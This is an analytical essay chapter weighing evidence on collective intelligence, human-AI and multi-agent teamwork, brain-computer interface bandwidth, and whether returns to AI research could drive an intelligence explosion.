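People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in 192 groups of two to five people.

In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in their scores, which is typical of intelligence tests for individuals. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The group factor predicted the result fairly well (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect), but the members' average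 intelligence hardly predicted it (0.18). A second study of 152 groups gave similar results. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took fairly equal turns speaking.

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reexamined six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that lack of effort had inflated the factor, because groups whose members don't try will do badly at every task, which looks like a shared lack of ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation, but agreed that the tests needed improvement.

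Two 2021 reviews disagree about the evidence for a general factor of collective intelligence. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for the factor. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that how a group worked together was about twice as important as its members' skill. But *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that Woolley and her coauthors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. Across eight samples, the factor's correlation with performance on other tasks was 0.26, so it explained only about 7% of the variation.

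Woolley and Malone helped write the favorable review, so it is not the independent confirmation that Rowe and colleagues wanted. Later, *High-performing teams* found no significant link between a group's intelligence and either its turn-taking or its members' skill at reading emotions. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) concluded that three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, fit the data better than the alternatives they tried.

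Even if Woolley and colleagues were entirely right, their finding would do little to support Heylighen's argument. Their factor ranks groups against other groups, so it cannot show whether connecting more people makes them more intelligent. They had 63 people do one of the tasks alone, but they do not report in their article whether the groups did better.

In 2006, Patrick Laughlin and colleagues compared students working in groups with students working alone. The students had to work out a code in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9, by asking for the answers to sums written in letters. Groups of three did better than the best of three people working separately, so connecting them helped. But groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

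### When everyone sees the same guesses

A crowd can also be accurate without any discussion, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If errors are squared, there is an exact rule:

error of the average guess = average error of the members − spread of their guesses

Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650. Each guess is 25 from the mean of 105, so the spread is 625. The squared error of the mean is 650 − 625 = 25.

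If they then see each other's guesses and move to 95 and 115, their average squared error falls from 650 to 125, and both guesses are much more accurate. But the mean is still 105, so their combined estimate has not improved.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found something close to this in an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles, in sessions of 12, and estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for accurate guesses. Between rounds, they saw the others' guesses or the average for some questions, and neither for the rest.

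The students' first guesses about murders averaged 838, because a few guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which gives such guesses less weight, was 174, close to the true figure of 198. When students could see each other's guesses, their answers converged and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. By the rule above, the typical student must have become more accurate, so the exchange spread knowledge the group already had without adding much to it.

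Influence can help a group in other conditions. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that whether influence helps depends on how the first guesses are distributed and on whether a few people have most of the influence. Suppose nine people correctly guess 100 and a tenth guesses 10,000, so the average is 1,090. If one member, chosen at random, gets an extra third of the weight, there is a 90% chance that the average falls to 760, closer to the correct answer. But when wild guesses are rare, equal influence works better.

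No single pattern of connections is best for every question. This is a difficulty for a global brain, which has to answer all kinds of questions through much the same links and rankings.

### People working with AI

An AI assistant can help someone do better than she would alone, even if the two together do no better than the assistant would alone. Outperforming whichever of the two is better is therefore a harder test than outperforming the person.

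In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had compared the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a substantial gain. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

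The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Someone who knows more than the AI can often tell when it is wrong, while someone who knows less will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

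People did better with AI at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creative work, and nearly all the AI systems were much weaker than today's.

Later trials found the same gap. In 2025 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors difficult questions about treating patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with their usual resources, but no higher than GPT-4 by itself.

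People using a language model can do much worse than the model does alone. In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full description. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Users often left out important details and did not always recognize the right suggestion.

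A trial at Procter & Gamble compared working with AI to working with another person. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who reported the trial in 2025, asked 776 of the company's professionals to develop product ideas, either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist. Half had access to GPT-4.

| Who worked on the idea | Quality, compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
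| Two people without AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| One person with AI | 0.37 higher |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 higher |

In the trial, working with a colleague made a clear difference to people without AI but almost none to people who had it. Pairs with AI were still the most likely to produce one of the very best ideas. The gains from connecting people to each other and to AI therefore do not simply add up. Nobody tested GPT-4 alone, so the trial cannot show whether the people improved on what GPT-4 would have produced.

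Chess suggests that people contribute less as machines improve. Vinge had wanted tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner can add very little. If other fields follow, networks of people and AI will keep getting more capable, but most of the improvement will come from the AI. That would fit Good's theory better than Heylighen's.

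### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results. They can exchange whole documents in seconds and don't get tired, so they might gain more from teamwork than people do.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent directed the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth mixed direction with debate. The experiment covered 260 combinations of task, team and model, with models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so any gain had to come from the way the agents worked together.

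| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average change over all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but there were very large gains and losses. Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read the regulatory news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a lead agent then combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent that had to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking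 up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did useful work, and the messages used up the budget.

Teams also tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a success rate of about 45%, above which coordination usually does more harm than good. This was their most reliable statistical result, though office work is a small exception. The result suggests that teams will help better models less on any given task, but people will also give those models harder tasks, on which a team may help again.

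Coordination takes much more work as a team grows. A single agent needed about 7 turns of reasoning per task, and the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their teams predicts 157 turns for a team of ten. On a fixed budget, that leaves each agent little capacity to reason about the task itself. Fred Brooks described the same problem among programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other, while ten people form 45. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building software each used the fewest tokens (short pieces of text) in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams, though token use doesn't measure how good the software was.

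The fixed budget makes the experiment by Kim and colleagues a fair test of whether connection alone adds intelligence. But a growing network's budget isn't fixed, since new members usually bring computers with them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several assistants beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own test of research tasks. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. The team was useful partly as a practical way to apply more computing to one question.

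Both results are compatible with large teams of agents doing valuable work, but they do not support the idea that intelligence rises automatically as more agents join. Most of OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 came from a single agent, which shows how much a model can do without a team.

### Is superintelligence already social?

Some recent writers think such comparisons are mistaken because individual intelligence was never very individual. Glen Weyl, who regards corporations and democracies as superintelligent, gave the example of Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories. Managers cannot teach every worker everything about building a car, but workers who received well-chosen information about the whole process could improve their own part of it, the Harvard Gazette reports. On this account, a group benefits when the right information reaches the right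 people, which is different from connecting everyone to everything.

Weyl also emphasizes common knowledge, which exists when everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each person can see that the emperor is naked, but nothing changes until a child laughs in public. The crowd learns nothing new about the emperor from the laugh, but can now act together. The guessing experiments don't measure this benefit, because a group can become much better at acting together without becoming better at estimating.

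But Weyl's examples also count against an intelligence explosion. If a corporation is superintelligent, then superintelligence is not enough to cause a singularity. He thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, but living standards barely rose for most of that time. Kaizen, a system for improving a system, made Japanese carmakers formidable, but it did not cause runaway growth in their productivity.

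Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, has a different argument for a global brain:

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent", meaning either better than people at everything or, like today's language models, far better at some things and worse at others.
2. At least one such AI becomes a global brain, with a worldwide presence on the Internet that includes or works with the leading apps and search engines.
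3. People become nodes in it, sending it information and changing their behavior in response to what it sends back.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

Conclusion: connected people become part of a global brain.

She thinks the first and third premises are already true, since social media users are in such a loop whenever a feed learns from their clicks, and she expects the second to become true within five to ten years. Unlike Heylighen, she puts the intelligence in the first premise, before the people are connected. They supply data and receive influence, but she doesn't argue that their participation makes the system better at solving problems. She worries that people will lose skills they hand over to chatbots, so participating could even make them worse at solving problems.

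The boundaries between Schneider's megasystems may also be unclear to users, because two companies' networks may share the same app. Anyone who wanted to measure whether a global brain was getting smarter would first have to decide what was part of it.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, come closest to Heylighen. They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results. They think the picture of a single mind improving itself until it is godlike is "almost certainly wrong". In their view, earlier leaps came from new forms of social life. Primates that lived in larger groups became more intelligent, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things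 that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy.

Part of their evidence comes from single models. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues found that when reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work on a hard problem, they produce something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. Strengthening this tendency made the models more accurate. The tendency also grew when researchers rewarded models only for right answers.

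This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but it weakens the case against a stand-alone AI. If one model can argue both sides, it does not need other people or machines to disagree with it. Evans and colleagues reply, in effect, that such a model is already a society. That makes "intelligence is social" true almost by definition, much as Heylighen's argument for the network succeeds by counting every successful machine as part of it.

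Their proposal for agents that create teams, whose members create further teams, is also untested as a route to an intelligence explosion. The teams that Kim and colleagues studied had only one layer of organization, yet used much of their budget on messages, which is a reason for caution. More layers would help only if the problem divided cleanly at each level.

### A single gain or a series of gains

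In the growth equation dW/dt = g × W<sup>a</sup>, where W is the world's knowledge, a better connection could raise either g or a. If it makes research faster by a fixed percentage, it raises g. Suppose teamwork improved all research by 81%, as the best team did for financial analysis. If a is 1, growth would rise from 7% a year to about 12.7%, and knowledge would double every five and a half years instead of every ten. That would transform the world, but growth would still be exponential. If a is 1.1, the same gain would bring the singularity forward from year 143 to year 79.

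Connection raises the exponent a only if its benefit grows as knowledge grows, though the increase can be small. If every doubling of knowledge improved the ways people and machines work together enough to speed up research by a further 7%, a would rise from 1 to 1.1. If problems also got harder by enough to cancel that gain, a would stay at 1.

None of these experiments measures whether a team's gains accelerate as it improves itself. In each, researchers give a group a task and a fixed way of working, then record how well it does. Kim and colleagues found that scores rose in a straight line with the models' general ability, with no sign of acceleration, but they did not let the teams improve themselves. In a better test, researchers would let a team redesign its own tools and organization over several rounds, measuring each improvement to see whether the gains grew or shrank. They would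 also need to run a single agent with the same budget, to separate the effect of the team from the effect of better models.

One of Schneider's examples shows how interaction can produce a series of gains. In 2019 OpenAI had AI agents play hide-and-seek against each other in a simulated room. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, so the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over. The hiders then put the ramps out of reach. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, so the hiders locked every box in place before the seekers could move. Each side's success gave the other a new problem to solve, so nobody had to design the lessons. But the series ended there, after hundreds of millions of games, because there was little else to discover in a room with a few boxes and ramps.

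## How fast people can exchange information with machines

If people are part of a loop in which each improvement leads to the next, their speed limits how fast the loop can run. Kurzweil, with his link from the neocortex to the cloud, and Kaku, with his brain-net, both assume that new hardware will let people exchange information much faster than by typing or talking. Heylighen's argument also depends on people, because he thinks they give the network its best contact with the world.

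### Ten bits per second

One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second. They counted only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, that includes which keys they press but not how hard they press them, because the force doesn't change the text.

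An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or 10 characters per second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Slow fingers do not explain this low rate, because it is similar when a person is only taking in information. In blindfold speedcubing, a player inspects a Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, and one record holder needed 5.5 seconds to take in which one he had, a rate of 11.8 bits per second.

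The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's estimates range from about 5 for memorizing strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. They give 13 for listening to English but 39 for speech in 17 languages, partly because the second figure takes less account of how predictable speech is.

The senses take in far more information than people act on. Each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion for the whole eye. People therefore act on roughly one bit in every 100 million. The eye processes a whole scene at once, but people make deliberate choices one at a time, and nobody knows why. Even a chess grandmaster considers one line of play and then another.

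Some researchers think the measure leaves out too much. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep people upright. Angle, who runs Paradromics, a company that makes high-capacity implants, estimates the rate for posture in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. If 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and change 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. This figure overstates how much a person chooses, since joints move together and each position largely follows from the last. But the dispute hardly affects a loop of inventions, because choosing which design to build next is a conscious task, and for conscious tasks Sauerbrei called the argument for a low rate "pretty airtight".

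A high-definition video stream carries about 5 million bits per second, while someone describing the same scene passes on about ten. People therefore add very little as sensors to a network full of cameras. They are much better at picking out the few bits that matter, so these figures give more support to Heylighen's argument that machines get their values from people than to his argument about contact with the world.

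### What implants can read

In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about moving a cursor, software recognizes the pattern of brain activity and moves the cursor.

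Few people have such implants. Neuralink had 21 users by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). It had shown investors a plan to reach 38 by the end of 2025, but ElonX's *Neuralink statistics* counts only 19 by then. In China, about 120 people had lived with an implant for more than a month by November 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's news report *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026). In March, a Chinese company won the world's first approval to sell such an implant, and doctors had since written 12 prescriptions for it. The implant controls an air-powered glove that helps people with spinal injuries grasp things, as 脑机新声's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) explains. The world total is probably in the hundreds, but adding up published counts is unreliable because, as Tu's *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (2026) points out, patient groups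 sometimes overlap.

Researchers usually test cursor control by asking a person to select a marked square from a grid. Selecting the right square out of 1,024 every second would be a rate of 10 bits per second. In 2017, the best of three people in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The personal records in ElonX's table range from 4.93 to 10.39, and Neuralink gives a range of 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse. Rates from different tests are hard to compare. For example, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports only 4.8 to 6.4 for an ordinary mouse.

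A brain-computer interface can reach a high rate without surgery. *A High-Speed Visual BCI Based on Hybrid Frequency–Phase–Space Encoding* reports about 7.8 bits per second using scalp electrodes to detect which of 80 flickering targets a person is looking at. This method only works for people who can move their eyes.

The best brain implants still produce text more slowly than a good typist. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two paralyzed people who typed at up to 22 words a minute, and Neuralink has reported 40. Implants that decode attempted speech are faster. A woman at Stanford reached 62 words a minute in 2023, according to Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*, and Sean Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco reported 78 the same year. The table converts these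 speeds to bits using Zheng and Meister's rate of 1 bit per character.

| Way of producing words | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by implant, Scientific American | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing by implant, Neuralink | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Speech implant, Stanford | 62 | 5.2 |
| Speech implant, San Francisco | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target | 140 | 11.7 |
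| Narrator speaking at a comfortable pace | 160 | 13.3 |

Speech implants can probably get faster. The Stanford researcher Frank Willett showed Germany's ethics council, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2025), slides quoting a user who said that trying to speak aloud was "like you're stuck in quicksand". Willett suggests decoding imagined speech instead, which is quicker. But even Neuralink's target would only bring a paralyzed person up to an ordinary speaking pace, which would be wonderful for that person but still far slower than a computer.

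In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the cursor record by orders of magnitude. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him as well as an implant. The records so far fit their prediction, but this is weak evidence because implant users have only just matched the speed of people using a mouse. An implant user who communicated much faster than able-bodied people would refute it.

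Paradromics' *Think Fast* advertises over 200 bits per second, but this device benchmark does not show that a person can communicate that fast. As Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, an implant may detect a word that someone is about to say, a word she is reading and a word she has decided to keep to herself. Only the first is a message, and she has to choose it. More electrodes reduce errors, but they don't make her choose faster. Jiang leaves open whether people form plans faster than their bodies can express them.

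### What implants can write

Sending information into the brain is harder. The most successful device is the cochlear implant, which more than a million people have. It stimulates the nerve from the ear through about 20 electrodes, and after some practice many users can follow a conversation at normal speed.

Devices for blind people bypass damaged parts of the eye. Europe has cleared a retinal implant for sale, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*, so Zheng and Meister's 2024 statement that such implants had been "altogether unsuccessful" is out of date. Brain implants are less advanced. In October 2026 a hospital in Chicago announced that a third person had received one that stimulates the visual cortex. Laws (2026), in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*, reports that the vision it produces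 is like looking through the holes of a colander and is too crude for reading or recognizing a face. Neuralink's version, Blindsight, had not yet been implanted in a person on December 3, when Musk said the first operation was imminent, according to zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*.

Producing a few spots of light falls far short of uploading a physics course, as Kaku imagines. Jiang doubts that even a perfect device could upload a physical skill. A pianist's brain activity has adapted to her own hands and muscles over years of correcting mistakes, so copying it into someone with different hands would not make him a pianist. Jiang does not extend this argument to abstract knowledge such as physics, where the obstacle is that nobody knows what pattern of brain activity to write.

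### From one brain to another

Brain-to-brain experiments read signals from one brain and write them to another, and they have passed very little information. In 2013 Miguel Pais-Vieira and colleagues linked pairs of rats, including the pair in the United States and Brazil that Kaku cites. One rat saw which of two levers to press. A computer turned its brain activity into electrical pulses in the brain of the second rat, which had to press the matching lever. The second rat chose correctly at most about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A choice between two levers carries one bit of information, and at 70% accuracy about 0.12 bits get through per choice.

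*Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* reports how a person in India sent the word "hola" to a person in France in March 2014. The sender imagined moving his hands for a 1 or his feet for a 0, and electrodes on his scalp picked up the difference. The bits travelled by email to France, where a robot aimed magnetic pulses at the receiver's brain so that he saw a flash of light for one digit and nothing for the other. The word took 20 bits, and the researchers sent it seven times to correct errors, for a total of 140 bits. At about two bits a minute, this took more than an hour.

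Later experiments linked more brains without sending much more information. In 2015 Arjun Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined three monkeys' brain signals to steer a virtual arm, but the monkeys coordinated by watching a screen. In 2019 Rajesh Rao's group at the University of Washington linked three people playing a game like Tetris. Two of them each sent one bit, to rotate the block or leave it, and the third decided what to do without seeing the whole board. The groups chose correctly 81% of the time.

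All of these show that a brain-net is possible in principle. None gives its members a faster way to communicate than pointing.

### A day's reading

An AI model can write much faster than a person can read. Suppose a fast model writes 200 tokens, or about 150 words, per second. Running nonstop, it produces about 13 million words a day. A person who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours a day reads 115,200 words, so she would need about 112 working days to read one day's output from a single copy of the model. An implant that doubled her reading speed would cut this to about 56 days, but a company may run thousands of copies.

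A person does not have to read everything a machine produces. A short instruction can have large effects when the recipient understands the context, just as a passenger can direct a taxi across a city by giving an address. Ten bits per second may be enough for setting goals. Some results are also quick to check. If a proof is written in Lean, a mathematician can read the statement of the theorem and let a computer check the proof. But no such checker exists for a new drug or a new AI design, and someone who approves a summary without understanding the details is relying on the machine's judgment.

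### Staying in the loop or leaving it

Human delays would slow Chalmers's speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose that people spend one month of the first 24-month doubling understanding results and deciding what to do next, and that faster computers shorten only the other 23 months. The table gives the length of each doubling in months, both if the human part stays at one month and if it doubles each time because there is more to understand.

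| Doubling | No people in the loop | One month of human time | Human time doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| 3rd | 6 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| 4th | 3 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 2.4 | 17.4 |
| 10th | 0.05 | 1.04 | 512 |

A fixed human delay turns hyperbolic growth into exponential growth. This rules out a mathematical singularity, but doubling every month is still growth of about 4,000-fold in a year, far too fast for most people to follow. In the last column, each doubling soon takes longer than the one before, and growth becomes roughly linear. So whether people can stay in a fast loop depends less on how many bits they exchange with the machines than on whether the work of understanding grows with the results.

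Heylighen could answer that billions of people can work at the same time. This helps when different people can check results separately, but each step in an intelligence explosion depends on the one before, and adding reviewers does not make any single step easier to understand.

Heylighen and Kurzweil face the same dilemma. People limit the speed of the improvement loop if they stay in it, but if they leave, the machines are improving themselves and the intelligence explosion no longer combines human and machine intelligence. Kaku avoids this dilemma because he doesn't expect an explosion.

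Kurzweil replies that the non-biological part of a merged mind would do nearly all the thinking, so slow neurons would not hold it back. His best argument is that 10 bits per second is the rate at which a whole person acts, and the parts of a mind can exchange information much faster. About 200 million nerve fibers join the two halves of the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, so these fibers could carry up to 2 billion bits per second. If the cloud were connected to the brain this closely, a person might experience its computations as her own thoughts, without having to read them. But the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may get around the speed limit on conscious thought.

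Such a connection is also a long way off. Experimental implants had about 100 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's had 1,024 in 2024, so the number doubled about every six years. At that pace, implants would have 200 million electrodes around 2130. To reach that number by 2045, they would have to double their electrodes about every 14 months. Kurzweil expects nanobots to replace electrodes, and in 2025 a group at MIT took a small step in that direction by injecting mice with tiny devices attached to immune cells. The cells carried the devices through the blood to the brain, where the devices stimulated neurons.

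Even a perfect connection would leave open what the brain contributes. One test would be for someone with a cloud extension to disconnect her brain from it for a day while the cloud part kept working. If the work suffered, her brain was doing something the cloud part could not, and the brain's speed would still matter. If the work went on just as well, the cloud part was a stand-alone AI that had merely been connected to her brain, and any intelligence explosion inside it would be the kind that Good described.

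## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines whose research ability grows faster than the research gets harder. Whether that happens depends on the returns to research, which is how much progress results from doubling research effort.

### Why the returns decide the outcome

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software and that the number of chips stays the same. Doubling the software's efficiency would then let those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

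If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers share the work, so each doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, total effort has to rise by only 41% per doubling, so the work grows more slowly than the workforce and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple per doubling, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

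The table gives the length of each doubling in months if the first takes a year.

| Returns (r) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 | 34 | 96 | 272 | 768 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 3.6 | 12 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

With r at 1.2, the infinite series would fit into about nine years, and with r at 3.6, into about two and a half, if no limit stopped it first. The threshold is the same as in the growth equations, because total effort E grows as dE/dt = g × E<sup>r</sup>, with r in place of the exponent a.

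### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known case for falling returns to research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided each field's growth rate by its number of researchers and found that this growth per researcher had fallen in farming, medicine and chips. Moore's law lasted as long as it did because the industry kept hiring more researchers. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, growth per researcher had fallen about 41-fold since the 1930s.

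Ideas can get much harder to find, though, while r stays well above 1. Chip research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor density doubled more than twenty times, which makes r about 5. For the US economy as a whole, r is only about a third, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures. If AI software behaved like the economy, each doubling would take four times as long as the last, and progress would soon slow to almost nothing. If it behaved like chips, each doubling would take a little over half as long as the last.

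Some of that gap comes from the choice of units, since a chip with twice the transistors isn't twice as useful. Efficiency is a sensible unit for AI software because it determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered the AI case by imagining a company where AI could do all the research but no new chips were added. Based on past gains in the efficiency of AI programs, they concluded that r could well be above 1, in which case progress would accelerate for a time. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a middle estimate of 1.2 for r and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, the values in the table. Even allowing for r to fall as software approached its limits, they estimated about a 60% chance of fitting three years of AI progress into less than one year,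 and about a 20% chance of fitting in ten.

A range of 0.4 to 3.6 is consistent with both a fizzle and an explosion, and better data might not narrow it much. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development is unusually well documented. Their estimates for some other kinds were above 1, with wide margins of error. Nobody knows which of these kinds AI research most resembles.

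### A million researchers sharing the same chips

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. An experiment usually involves training a model, which takes chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than for the final training of the models it released. A million AI systems doing research would have to share the chips that a few thousand people use now. If half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to waiting for results, instant thinking would make it only twice as fast.

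Davidson replied that researchers who are short of computing power can plan experiments more carefully, abandon bad ones early and try ideas on small models first. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size.

The last two replies work only if small experiments are informative. Some methods work on a small model and fail on a large one. If researchers have to test everything at the scale of the leading models, and those models keep growing, then more efficient software doesn't let them run many more tests.

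Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that the answer depends on how easily research labor can substitute for computing. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their simpler model, labor could substitute for computing quite easily. In another, which counted how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its leading AI models, it could hardly do so at all. Both models covered the same four companies but differed in which experiments they treated as important, and the data don't show which is right.

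### How much of the work AI does

AI companies now use a great deal of AI labor. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in September 2026, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). In a speech published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company's researchers write almost ten times as much code as they did in its first four years. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March, and that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had contributed insights on pretraining.

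So AI takes part in building its successors. But most of these figures measure only effort, while r relates effort to progress. Ten times as much code may bring much less than ten times the progress, particularly if the agents write code that nobody would have paid a person to write.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a measure of the progress of the company's models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well they predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI tested them on its own code, which it had held back from training.

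Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with an example. The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like" and takes its negative natural logarithm. The average of these values over all the tokens is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts the loss back into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token.

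| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
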